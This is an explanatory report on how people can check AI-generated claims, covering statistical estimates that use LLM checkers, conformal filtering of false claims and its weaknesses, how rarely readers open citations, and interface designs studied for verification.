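With the weaker checker, ordinary PPI is worse than ignoring the checker. The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the checker's labels by a weight between 0 and 1. As *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains, the method estimates this weight from the data and gives little weight to a poor checker. In the example, 300 human labels combined with the weaker checker are as informative as about 400 human labels alone, which would save roughly 7 to 17 hours of human work. With the better checker, they are as informative as about 1,000, which would save roughly 47 to 117 hours.

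The same paper sets a minimum of 15 labelled items, because earlier research found that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. Fifteen is far too few for rare errors. If 5% of claims are unsupported, there is a 46% chance that a sample of 15 contains none of them.

An overseer can also label more of some kinds of claims than others. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) shows that the uncertainty from the labelled sample depends on how much the human and model labels differ. Suppose half of a system's claims are about text and half are about tables, and the checker disagrees with people on 5% of the text claims and 20% of the table claims. If the checker's misses and false alarms balance out within each group, labelling twice as many table claims as text claims gives the most precise estimate.

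### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

PPI only estimates how many claims are unsupported, while conformal filtering, the threshold method described earlier, removes them. Its guarantee holds on average over outputs, so a tolerated error rate of 10% doesn't mean that any particular report is 90% likely to be free of false claims.

Setting the threshold also takes human time. A 1% tolerance requires at least 99 labelled outputs, and with exactly 99 the method has to use the strictest threshold that any of them needs. Outputs in the study by Niwa and colleagues averaged 11 claims each. At that rate, people would have to label about 1,100 claims, which would take roughly 75 to 185 hours.

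In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of conformal filtering on biographies, maths problems and search questions. In one test, they set the threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to claims from smaller open models. The share of outputs with no false claims could fall below the target, and the drop was especially large for maths. In one setup, some entailment-based scorers still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims. Their behaviour also changed with the model.

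The researchers also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the filtered outputs fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples restored the guarantee but left many more outputs empty. Adding too few did not, and in practice an overseer wouldn't know how many to add.

Empty outputs can make the filter look better than it is, because the usual measure counts them as correct. Suppose the filter empties 40 of 100 reports, and 50 of the other 60 contain no false claims. The filter meets a 90% target, although only 83% of the non-empty reports are fully correct. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many outputs are empty and whether the rest still answer the question.

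Even with the guarantee, people have to keep checking random samples to find out whether new reports still resemble the labelled examples. The guarantee is least dependable just after a developer changes the model or the kind of task.

### Do readers open the citations?

Citations let readers do some of the checking, but few readers use them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source it cited. The true figure could be somewhat different, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the overviews in April, after the searches. The rate may also be low partly because many searches don't need checking.

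People click on references more often in experiments that ask them to judge an answer, but still not very often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, pointing at about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%.

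In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 189 of 308 participants never opened a source. When participants opened one, they took about twice as long and were correct 60% of the time, compared with 49% when they didn't. When the model's answer was wrong, 37% of those who opened a source gave the right answer, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more often.

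Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and about 95% said they sometimes check answers. This is compatible with the low click rates, because even someone who checks one answer in a hundred checks sometimes. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that readers will catch errors that earlier checks missed.

### Helping people check

Showing people the relevant passages can save time without making them miss more errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) had 162 people judge short answers about three science news articles, with about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three passages found by a search, and the last saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's average accuracy and acceptance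 rates.

| What people saw | Time per correct judgment | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

The explanations saved the most time but made people miss more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy was only five points lower with explanations (81%) than with the full article (86%), because most answers were correct and people readily accepted them. The researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer, so a model asked to argue both sides might do less harm. For answers that summarised or combined information, people were also more accurate with the full article than with explanations, and possibly than with passages.

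Highlighting can have a similar effect. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) used colours to link facts in a model's answer to the same facts in the question. The 63 participants took 47 seconds per answer with the colours and 62 without them. With the colours, they recognised 84% of correct answers instead of 79%, but caught only 55% of wrong ones instead of 72%. At those rates, the highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. Even then, people miss more errors, so this kind of highlighting is a poor choice for an overseer.

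Other designs mainly help people find the right document. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people sets of 60 documents, with evidence for the summary already highlighted. Arranging the documents by the part of the summary they related to cut the time for ten tasks from 12.3 minutes to 8.2 and raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.6 out of 10. Most of the improvement came from questions about topics and relevance. People did not get significantly better at identifying contradicted or unsupported claims, but a study this small could easily miss a modest improvement.

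The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed generally preferred quoted excerpts to bare links, because excerpts show which part of a source the answer relies on. Some thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was correct or came from the source. An interface that shows a checker's score should therefore explain what the number measures.

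An uncertainty display can also direct readers to the answers that most need checking. With one of the displays tested in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants clicked links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. Without any display, they did not check wrong answers significantly more or less often than right ones. Even with this display, they opened no link for about four in five wrong answers.
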